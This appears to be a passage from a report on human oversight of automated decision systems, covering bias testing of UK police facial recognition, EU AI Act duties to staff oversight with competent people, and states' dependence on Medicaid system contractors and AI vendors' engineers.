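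Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a picture from a security camera or phone with stored photographs. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, and police search it around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The search software comes from a different company, Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested this software on photographs of 401 of the participants from 2022. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph among about 180,000 stored images, and 3,914 for people who did not. In the second set, any match above the threshold was false.

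| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that found the right person | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| False-match rate, Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| False-match rate, Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| False-match rate, Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| False-match rate, Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| False-match rate, white women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
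| False-match rate, white men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. At 0.70, it was five times as likely, but the gap between the two rates had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57. A force that looked only at the ratio might think that lowering the threshold had made the system fairer.

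Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different disparity. The software then found the right person in 99% of searches for Asian men and 83% of searches for Black men.

A false match in the database can turn someone whose custody photograph is on file into a suspect, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the unknown person in the picture. It does not directly harm the unknown person.

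### Who chose the threshold

NEC's default threshold for the live system was 0.60, and ID Tech Wire reports that the Met used it. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield told MPs about the bias at low thresholds but said he believed police did not use them. NPL could recommend a setting but had no power to impose one.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the database's facial recognition was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

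The fall does not show how many useful leads the forces had lost. In NPL's test, the system still found the right person 92% of the time at a threshold of 0.90. So either most of the lost leads were false, or real crime images score much lower than NPL's photographs. The forces could have found out which by checking a sample of the lost leads.

The council and the Home Office would not disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says the operational setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches, a rate NPL's tests reached only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. It also says that a trained operator and an investigator review every match. This review is a real safeguard, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But NPL did not test the review, and the judges in Bridges had already held that human review does not replace knowledge of the software's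 bias.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the results came out. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, and says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current search.

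### The law since Bridges

The next major challenge concerned the Met. In February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion.

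The High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's facial recognition policy on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The judges found that the policy, unlike the one in *Bridges*, set clear limits on where police could use the cameras and whom they could look for. They also refused to admit expert reports on how effective the technology was, because their task was to decide whether the policy was lawful.

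The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, so the court did not decide whether the Met's testing satisfied it. According to The Record, the judges described the arguments about discrimination as "thin submissions". *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The duty to check for bias therefore still stands, but there is little guidance on how much testing is enough. By the end of April, the campaigners were raising money for an appeal (Big Brother Watch, *Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026).

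The Home Office opened a consultation on a firmer legal framework in December 2025. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Big Brother Watch was still asking the Met to wait for Parliament to legislate. The Met was instead planning more fixed cameras, after a six-month pilot in Croydon during which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests.

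### What a force needs to use an outside test

Someone in the force has to read the full test results as well as the summary. The police web page *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) says that NPL found no demographic variation when police used NEC's software to search stored photographs. That was true of searches for people who were in the database. Among people who were not in it, Mansfield found that 17 scored 0.56 or more against a stranger's photograph, of whom 11 were Black and two were white.

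Essex Police began using live recognition software from another company, Corsight, in August 2024 and commissioned studies of it from the University of Cambridge and NPL. Both found that the software recognised Black men best, but only Cambridge found the difference statistically significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the force paused deployments when it received the Cambridge results, and later asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, to interpret both studies. He advised against setting the threshold above 55 on Corsight's scale, because the police would miss too many offenders. Lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%. The force settled on 55.

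Essex got outside help with the statistics, but it still had to understand what the figures meant for its own deployments. Its account does not give the watchlist size behind the 0.23%. If that figure is a share of passers-by and comes from NPL's largest watchlist, of 180,000 photographs, there would be one extra false alarm for about every 430 people. With 1,800 photographs, the rate would be closer to one in 43,000. The demographic mix of the watchlist also matters, and Essex does not routinely record it.

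Forces also have to compare the test conditions with those on their own streets, and they need staff who would notice a drop in recognition. At a match threshold of 0.60, the recognition rate was 91% in thinner crowds and 85% in denser ones. On the busiest day it was 77% for people shorter than 170 cm, probably because others blocked the camera's view. In Cardiff the cameras failed in extreme heat, and the replacement recognised far fewer people until NPL adjusted the settings for smaller, less frontal faces.

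All five of NPL's test days were bright and sunny, including the three on Oxford Street in July. The Met plans to start using permanent cameras there this December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). NPL's results are weak evidence of accuracy on a dark winter afternoon.

The police database differs from NPL's test set most in size. It holds about 100 times as many images, and false matches become more common as a database grows. At a match threshold of 0.85, the overall false-match rate in searches for people who are not in the database could rise from 0.2% to roughly 20%. This is a rough estimate, because the police database also has a different mix of people and many repeat photographs.

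NEC told the court that it typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, and each version needs a new test. The police database still used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software when the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested it, though the company had released several updates since (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Forces therefore need to know which version they run, and to choose the threshold again when the version changes, because scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable. Testers can reuse earlier data instead of recruiting hundreds of people again. NPL (2026) tested Corsight's software on the 2022 dataset, although this means the newer result relies on data collected on the same five sunny days.

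## The EU AI Act: the duty to staff oversight with competent people

From 2 December 2027, organisations in the European Union that use AI for hiring or another listed high-risk purpose will generally have to assign its oversight to people competent to do it. This duty comes from the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act requires competent overseers directly, whereas the judges in *Bridges* had to derive a duty to check a vendor's product from general equality law. The Act does not define what overseers have to know, and there is still little official guidance on this.

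### How the Act divides the work

Suppose a furniture retailer with 600 employees gets 2,000 job applications a year. It buys a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and shortlists the top 400. A recruiter checks the shortlist before inviting anyone to an interview.

Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* explains that recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The retailer can't avoid the duties by leaving the final decision to the recruiter. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether it is high-risk.

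The vendor has to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the vendor can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the retailer to carry out, or do both. It might add a button that reinstates a rejected applicant, or tell the retailer to reread some rejected CVs every month.

The vendor must also supply instructions that are complete, correct and clear. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must cover, including the tool's purpose, the accuracy the vendor measured, known circumstances that could reduce it, and how to interpret the output. The vendor has to give performance figures for particular groups of people and information about the training data only "when appropriate". A vendor might use this phrase to leave out figures for older applicants, though that would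 be hard to defend for a hiring tool.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the retailer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The retailer must also follow the vendor's instructions, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and its own workers' representatives that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities.

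Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", but does not mention testing it on their own applicants, patients or claimants. If the instructions require little monitoring, a retailer could follow them and never learn that its hiring tool rejects good applicants, so it would have no reason to suspend the tool. South Wales Police lost in court because it had not tried to find out whether its software was biased. Article 26 does not explicitly require deployers to check for bias, but equality law still applies to the retailer.

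The retailer would need much more expertise if it made the tool itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. It takes on the vendor's duties, so it has to work out the agent's limits instead of reading about them.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 lists five things the vendor must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The vendor can't teach all of them. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, goes through all five in a non-binding guide for vendors and deployers.

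Overseers must first be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour. The recruiter needs to know which jobs and which kinds of CV the tool handles badly. The vendor can explain what its own tests found, but the retailer has to test the tool on applicants to its own jobs. The recruiter sees only the 400 applicants whom the tool puts forward, so somebody has to read a random sample of the other 1,600. If recruiters read 100 of those applications without seeing the tool's scores and would have interviewed 15 of the applicants, the tool is probably turning away about 240 suitable applicants a year (15% of 1,600), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 150 to 370.

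Checking whether the tool treats groups differently is harder. The retailer can compare men with women or younger with older applicants fairly easily, but stricter data protection rules apply to ethnic origin, religion and disability. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and keep it from other parties. This last condition may make it difficult to use an outside tester, so a company without its own analyst might not be able to use the new rule. The amendment does not require anyone to run such a test.

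Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still lost accuracy when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. AESIA recommends a more useful measure, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs. The vendor builds this mode for a test environment, where the deployer uses it to train and assess staff. For example, the tool might give a high score to a warehouse job applicant who lacks the required forklift licence, and the retailer would see whether the recruiter noticed.

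The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job, or only that the CV resembles those of people past recruiters chose. The vendor has to explain which it is, because the recruiter can't tell from the number. AESIA also suggests showing what change to the input would have led to a different result. If an applicant's score would rise by 20 points without an 18-month gap in employment, a recruiter who knows the gap was parental leave has a good reason to disregard the score.

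Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to override it, in any particular case. The vendor can provide the override button, but the retailer's own managers have to teach the recruiter what the job needs and when to disagree with the tool. AESIA recommends that a person validate every decision in high-risk uses, even when there are many. At five minutes per CV, this would take the retailer about 167 hours a year, roughly a month of one recruiter's time, and it probably bought the tool to avoid this work. AESIA also wants the system to record both its own proposal and the person's final decision, which would let an evaluator see where the two differ.

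Finally, overseers must be able to stop the system safely. The vendor can teach the mechanics in a few minutes, but the retailer has to decide who may stop the tool, on what evidence, and what will happen to the waiting applications. AESIA advises having a plan to keep the process running. Without one, a recruiter may hesitate to stop the tool because nobody has time to read 2,000 CVs.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration and border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate.

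### The weaker duty to train all staff

Article 4 covers *AI literacy*, the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. It has applied since February 2025 to vendors and deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relieving companies of this duty, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a weaker form. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the change by comparing the new wording with the old.

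| | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, 2024 | Vendors and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff have enough AI literacy |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage vendors and deployers to take such measures |
| Text in force since 27 July 2026 | Vendors and deployers | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any individual's level |

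The Commission and member states must now help companies with this, and the Commission has to publish practical examples. In its article *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomes the legislators' decision to change Article 4 instead of removing it.

The new wording doesn't weaken Article 26's requirement for competent overseers. The sentence about not guaranteeing anyone's level of AI literacy applies only to the literacy duty. The retailer may offer its sales staff only a short course on chatbots, but a course certificate should not be enough if the recruiter who oversees the hiring tool doesn't understand it.

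### Dates, older systems and fines

The EU originally planned to apply the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to its recitals, which set out the reasons for a law, the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

Some systems may stay outside these rules for much longer. If the vendor first sold a system in the EU before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. Under the recitals, this means the first sale of that type and model. The retailer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided the vendor had first sold it in 2027 and had not changed its design significantly. This may not last, because many vendors update their products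 often. The retailer would have to know whether an update was significant, and would probably have to ask the vendor. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A city that uses the same tool must comply by then even if the vendor never changes it.

Under Article 99 of the Act, authorities can fine a vendor for breaching its duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, and a deployer for breaching Article 26. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The amendment extends the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", which according to Orrick are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. If the retailer has a turnover of €100 million,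 its maximum fine drops from €15 million to €3 million. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a welfare agency may face no fine.

Article 99 sets no specific fine for neglecting AI literacy, which leaves most penalties to national law. However, the Commission's AI Office can fine companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them. The AI Office generally supervises AI systems whose vendor, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the retailer's tool were one of these, the AI Office would supervise the vendor and a national authority would supervise the retailer. The two authorities might have to work out together whether an oversight failure came from poor instructions or an unsuitable recruiter.

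### What guidelines and standards cover so far

The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk but do not set out what an overseer must know. The Commission published them after missing a February deadline, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Skadden expects them to influence regulators even though they are not strictly binding (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

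The Commission also planned to issue guidelines on the duties of vendors and deployers in 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. Under the July amendment, the Commission must cover Article 26 in its guidelines, among other subjects, and should pay particular attention to smaller companies and local public authorities.

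The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with its requirements if the system follows a *harmonised standard*, one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU has published in its official journal. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note, they had published only one standard for high-risk AI by 21 October 2026, on quality management in organisations that supply AI systems.

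A draft standard on human oversight came out in August 2026, and the German standards body DIN took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes testing for automation bias, training material for overseers, and functions to override or reverse an output. The only heading that mentions competency concerns people who review matches from remote biometric identification. The British standards body BSI's page on the draft, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The finished standard could therefore improve the training material the retailer gets from its vendor, but it probably won't settle whether a particular recruiter is competent.

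International guidance may address some of the same issues. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which was open for comments until February 2026. Following the ISO and IEC guidance would create a presumption of compliance with the Act only if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

AESIA's guide is more specific than any of these about preparing staff. It recommends training everyone who works with a system, assessing their understanding of it, and taking particular care when a new version arrives. But it sets no pass mark for the assessment, and Spain's guidance does not bind authorities in other countries.

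### Whether "necessary competence" is too vague

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that nobody explains how to meet the requirement for a competent person, how authorities will enforce it or who that person is. McClune says companies dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI and now pay some of them higher rates as contractors to supervise it. Appointing an overseer also does not guarantee independent human judgment. McClune notes that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who grade its models' answers, and that several reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the work.

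AESIA has tried to explain how to comply, but a retailer that wants to know whether its recruiter is competent enough currently has no binding text to consult.

Competence also depends on what the vendor discloses, because a recruiter can't allow for a weakness that the instructions leave out. Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis model gave accuracy figures, as Article 13 would require, but hospitals could not tell from them how the model would perform before doctors suspected sepsis.

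One argument for flexibility is that oversight work varies so much. AESIA's two running examples are a doctor who approves doses for an insulin pump and an official who decides how much aid a family gets, and no single qualification would suit both. The Act lets deployers organise their own staff and resources for oversight. A fixed requirement, such as a 20-hour course, would be easier to enforce, but the Pakistani trial suggests that people can complete such a course and still accept bad advice.

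The other objection is cost, which the EU's legislators cited when they weakened Article 4. They wrote that strict literacy duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They referred to data on the burden but gave no figures, and their argument was about training all staff, which costs much more than preparing one or two overseers.

The retailer would need a little over eight hours to reread 100 rejected CVs. A bakery with 40 applicants a year has too few to measure a tool's error rate, but it could read every CV in about three hours and do without the tool. Small hospitals also have too few cases, but doing without a tool is harder for them because nobody can watch every patient all day for early signs of sepsis.

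The duty could be enforced despite its vagueness. An authority could ask the retailer how many planted errors its recruiter caught, how often the recruiter overrode the tool, and who has the power to stop it. If the recruiter had missed most of the errors and never overridden a score, it would be hard to call the oversight competent under any definition. With this approach, a small company could still choose its own training.

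Authorities will find it harder to deal with what vendors don't disclose. They can fine a vendor for incomplete instructions, but only after somebody discovers what is missing. The retailer is well placed to do that because it has the CVs of the people its tool rejected, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to look at them.

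## Suppliers that sell expertise along with the system

An organisation that can't run or check a system itself can buy the expertise from the system's supplier. Most American states do this for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, and AI developers now similarly send engineers to their customers. This helps many buyers get systems working that they could not manage alone. But the buyer then depends on the supplier to explain what is wrong with the supplier's own product, how long a repair will take and who should pay for it.

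### How states came to depend on Medicaid contractors

Each state uses a computer system to decide who qualifies for Medicaid. A few run their own, and the rest rely on contractors, mainly the consulting firm Deloitte. According to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (2024), 25 states have given Deloitte contracts for these systems, worth at least $6 billion in total. The states own the systems, and Deloitte designs, builds or operates them. The systems mostly apply rules that people wrote, as Michigan's MiDAS did, though some states are adding AI.

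In fiscal year 2025, the federal and state governments spent $9.0 billion on Medicaid computer systems of all kinds, and 82% of it went to contractors, according to *State Medicaid Enterprise Systems* (2026), a brief by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. As a result, MACPAC writes, the contractors' staff hold "a significant portion of both program and technical knowledge."

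The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing an approved system and 75% of the cost of running it. The same rates apply to in-house work, so the subsidy doesn't directly favour contractors. But it gives states less reason to bargain with them, because a $500,000 change may cost the state only $50,000.

Deloitte has operated Bridges, Michigan's eligibility system for Medicaid and food aid, since 2006. (Bridges is separate from MiDAS, which FAST Enterprises supplied.) According to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (2026), the state's auditor found in 2010 that Michigan could not maintain and operate Bridges independently because the contractor had not passed on its knowledge and skills. The auditor said this had added $50 million to the original contract of about $70 million. In a later bid, Deloitte argued that its history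 with Bridges made it "the ideal vendor".

Michigan now says it is fully capable of running Bridges on its own, though its $197.4 million contract with Deloitte lasts until 2030. A state may reasonably pay for work it could do itself, but outsiders cannot check Michigan's claim unless state employees have, for example, released an update without Deloitte's help.

### Paying for changes and repairs

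A state's contract typically sets aside a fixed number of hours a year for changes to the system. If the state needs more, it has to postpone some changes or pay extra. Deloitte says it repairs defects for free and bills only for changes, such as those required by a new law. A lot of money can therefore depend on whether a fault counts as a defect.

A court case in Florida shows how hard this can be to settle. In 2022 Florida got federal approval to extend Medicaid coverage after childbirth from two months to twelve. In April 2023 state officials discovered that the system had gone back to giving mothers two months. At a trial in 2024, Harikumar Kallumkal, the Deloitte manager in charge of the system, first testified that it had been providing twelve months. He then said he did not consider the problem a defect, but that Deloitte had fixed it free of charge. He added that a separate defect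 had prevented some historical data needed for these decisions from loading, and that he did not know how many cases it had affected.

The advocacy groups that brought the case also objected that Florida's letters did not explain why people were losing their coverage. When the state asked how much work it would take to change the letters, Deloitte estimated about 28,000 hours. Florida sets aside 12,600 hours a year for all revisions. Kallumkal acknowledged under cross-examination that extra hours mean more revenue for Deloitte. The company later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000 hours, leaving 600 for all other revisions that year. This does not prove that Deloitte inflated the first estimate, but to challenge it, Florida would have needed its own engineers who knew the system well enough to make a rival estimate.

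In Kentucky, a problem with the system blocked a woman's online application after she lost her coverage in June 2023. The state resolved it ten months later through a change request that cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours, or a little under $150 an hour. A Deloitte spokesperson told KFF Health News, "We don't get a change request to fix an issue." Kentucky said the request addressed a limitation of the system, not a technical fault. If Deloitte had built what the state specified, it was fair for the state to pay for something better, but someone would have to compare the specification with the code to find out whether it had.

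Fixing the software may not undo the harm it has caused. In April 2022 Georgia identified a defect that made its system take back too much from families who had been overpaid food aid or cash assistance, in some cases their entire benefit. The defect may have affected more than 25,000 cases. Deloitte's fix went live in February 2024, but the state needed a separate change request to correct the existing cases in bulk.

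While states wait, their caseworkers work around the faults. Texas had 45 active workarounds in 2023, one of them almost 14 years old. The caseworkers who use them know where the system fails, so a state that wants to rebuild its own expertise could start by asking them.

Tennessee's limit on payments for changes outside the contract's original scope rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The state says it does not pay for vendor errors, and attributes the increase to modernisation and new federal requirements during the pandemic. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the Constitution in how it handled coverage under TennCare, its Medicaid programme. He wrote that the system "is flawed, and TennCare knows that it is flawed".

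Deloitte replies that such large systems will always have some faults, that millions of people get benefits through them every day, and that some changes take only a day. It also says that delays in making changes are often not its doing. These are reasonable points. KFF Health News based its investigation on court records, audits, public documents and interviews, which are useful for finding failures but don't give an error rate. It also didn't compare Deloitte's systems with those that states run themselves, so its reporting doesn't show that states would make fewer mistakes without a contractor.

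### New work rules and the arrival of AI

A new federal law generally gives states until 1 January 2027 to start checking that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. Contractors' estimates for changes under the law total at least $45.6 million in just five states, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (2026). In Iowa, the consulting firm Accenture estimated that a work requirement the state had planned itself would cost up to $7 million. Four months later, it estimated $20.3 million for the federal requirement and other Medicaid changes in the law.

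CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, announced that ten contractors had pledged $600 million in savings to help states make the changes. Vermont could not use the discount its contractor, Optum, offered, because it applied to a particular module, and a state official said that adopting that module would mean "moving to a new system when we don't have to". A discount on new software may not help a customer that can't easily leave its old system.

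States are also turning to AI to handle the extra work. Six state agencies have committed to AI tools and 21 more are considering them, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*. Missouri says AI could help it process documents, match data and answer people's questions (The Beacon, 2026). New Mexico is developing AI to help with documents such as timesheets and class schedules, but an official insists that caseworkers will make the decisions (Kiowa County Press, *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*). Deloitte is marketing AI tools for the new rules to the states whose systems it already runs.

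Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, caseworkers need the original records to catch the AI's errors. If the tool misreads 80 hours on a blurred timesheet as 30, a caseworker who sees only "30 hours, requirement not met" will probably refuse the claim. Jenn Thom of Code for America, a non-profit that works on public services, told StateScoop that generative AI needs a monitoring plan and is the wrong choice for retrieving an exact figure from a structured source.

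CMS publishes a list of vendors but says it has not determined whether their products meet federal requirements, and it encourages states to evaluate them. That leaves the testing to agencies that already rely on contractors for much of their technical knowledge. Missouri planned to hire a second contractor to make sure it introduced the work rules properly (KFF Health News' *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems*, 2025). A second company has less reason to hide the first one's mistakes, but the state still needs someone who can judge between them if they disagree.

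### Engineers from the AI developers

Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces, hospitals and businesses, built its business model on sending "forward deployed engineers" to work with customers. These engineers connect the software to the customer's data, adapt it to the customer's work, and tell Palantir's product teams what the software lacks. When Palantir went public in 2020, it told investors that it often ran pilots for new customers at a loss, expecting larger contracts to follow.

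OpenAI and Anthropic have taken up the same practice and set up businesses of their own to help customers use their models. Customers need the help because a language model can do so many things that a bank or hospital may not know where to begin. The developer's engineers have seen how the model fails for other customers, so they are likely to spot a badly designed prompt or a missing safeguard much sooner than a hospital's own staff.

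Suppose a hospital asks a developer's engineers to build an assistant that summarises patients' records before an operation. The engineers know that the model sometimes leaves out details in the middle of a long document, but they don't know the hospital. An anaesthetist there knows that an old note about a difficult intubation matters more than last month's blood pressure. Building a good set of test cases takes both kinds of knowledge, and that set may be worth more to the hospital than the assistant itself. With 300 real records and an agreed list of what each summary must contain, the hospital can check every new version of the model and try a competitor's model on the same records.

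If the engineers leave and take the test cases with them, the hospital has no way to tell when the assistant stops working. The dependence could be greater than in Medicaid, because an AI developer also controls the underlying model and can change or retire it. Its engineers have little reason to recommend a competitor's model or suggest that the task doesn't need AI. An independent consultant can do both more easily, but knows less about the model and may have commercial ties of its own.

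### What the vendor gains from the buyer's ignorance

Medicaid officials have long complained about the imbalance. Matt Salo, a consultant who used to lead their national association, told KFF Health News that the contractors have the expertise and are "kind of running circles around the state capacity". A vendor can benefit from this without lying, by choosing which figures to present, describing a fault as a limitation, or proposing a larger repair than the customer needs.

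Much oversight expertise is what economists call a *credence good*, something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repairs are the standard example, since a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. If a vendor's experts test a fraud model and report no serious bias, a welfare agency with no evaluators of its own will see the same daily output whether the test was thorough or careless. Unlike a hospital that finds a patient's sepsis too late, the agency may never learn of its mistake, because someone whose coverage it wrongly ends may not contact it.

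Lock-in can keep even an unhappy buyer with its vendor, because switching means moving the data, rebuilding the rules, retraining staff and keeping payments going throughout. Competition for the next contract may also be weak. Healthcare Dive points out that many states consider only vendors with experience of Medicaid systems, which makes it hard for new companies to enter. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, blames federal funding rules and tight deadlines for pushing states towards the companies they already use. States can still leave, as Tennessee did when it cancelled a contract with Northrop Grumman over long delays. But in 2016 it hired another large contractor, Deloitte, whose contract is now worth $1.12 billion over ten years.

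The vendor may also escape the legal consequences of a failure. Neither the Florida nor the Tennessee lawsuit named Deloitte as a defendant. Deloitte says the states own the systems and make the policy decisions. This matters legally because Medicaid law makes the states responsible for coverage, but a state that can't examine its own system has little practical control over that coverage. Commercial software contracts also often cap what the vendor owes if the product fails, so the buyer bears most of a large loss.

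Payment terms can make oversight better or worse. Epic paid hospitals for having predictive models in use, which gave the hospitals no reason to test them. Senator Ron Wyden has accused Medicaid contractors of profiting when people don't get health care. Deloitte denies that its payments depend on how many people lose coverage, and Conduent, another contractor, says that it generally earns less when enrolment falls (EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026)). None of the companies gave the senators the contracts they had asked for, so outsiders can't check either answer. Billing by the hour creates a more ordinary problem, because a vendor that gains nothing when a claimant loses coverage may still gain when the state needs a lengthy change to prevent that from happening again.

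### What pushes vendors to do better

A vendor that wants more work has reason to do its current work well. Deloitte cites its record in other states when it bids, so it could lose contracts elsewhere after a well-known failure in one state. Reputation matters less when failures stay hidden. KFF Health News needed public records requests to learn about many of the faults, and some came out only when a Deloitte manager testified in court. If a state renews a contract because it can't leave, the vendor also gets repeat business even if its work was poor.

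The best argument for relying on a vendor is that it serves many customers. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 may look like bad luck in a small state, but a company that runs systems for 25 states could recognise a pattern. It could warn all of them after the first discovery and afford specialists whom no single state would employ full time.

Deloitte's statements conflict on how far this applies to Medicaid. In Michigan it promised "technical expertise drawn from across the nation", based on similar systems in 31 other states. But Kenneth Smith, the executive who leads its human services work, told KFF Health News that a change request in one state probably has nothing to do with another state, because each system is custom-built. Both statements can be partly true, since engineers may carry general experience from state to state even if the code differs. The systems also aren't entirely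 separate, since Deloitte built Tennessee's partly from components of Georgia's.

Similar errors have also appeared in different states. In 2023 Texas wrongly enrolled a woman with Down syndrome in a limited programme for women's health and family planning. The following year, mental health advocates in Michigan reported that people with disabilities were being enrolled automatically in a similar programme there. Deloitte works on both states' systems. Nobody has shown that the errors had the same cause, and Michigan says its later change to the system did not correct an error. Still, a warning about the Texas error would have given Michigan good reason to check. A vendor's work in several states helps its customers spot such patterns only if the vendor looks for them and reports what it finds.

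### Why nobody may pay for a useful test

Deployers could also share the cost of testing a vendor's product. In a hypothetical example, a team that tests one benefits system costs $400,000 a year and saves each agency using the system $120,000 a year in appeals, repairs and repayments. No agency would hire the team alone, because it would lose $280,000 a year. If 20 agencies split the cost, each pays $20,000 and comes out $100,000 ahead. Four agencies would be enough to make the team worthwhile.

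The agencies may still fail to set up the team. If it publishes its results, an agency that pays nothing still gets the full $120,000, so every agency has a reason to let the others pay. The vendor could solve this by running the tests itself and adding $20,000 to each customer's bill. But the vendor would then decide what to test and report, and it would lose sales if the results were bad.

The problem is worse when most of the harm falls on claimants. Suppose the team also prevents $500,000 a year of harm to the people one agency serves, such as unpaid rent and missed treatment. The total benefit at that agency is then $620,000 a year, so society would gain even if the team served only that agency. But the agency still compares its own benefit of $120,000 with the team's cost of $400,000 and doesn't hire anyone. If almost all of the harm falls on claimants, the agency may not even pay for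 a share of a team.

| Invented example, per agency and year | Agency saves | Claimants save | Agency pays | Does the agency gain? | Is it worth it overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own team, harm to claimants ignored | $120,000 | – | $400,000 | No | No |
| Team shared by 20, harm to claimants ignored | $120,000 | – | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Own team, harm to claimants counted | $120,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | No | Yes |
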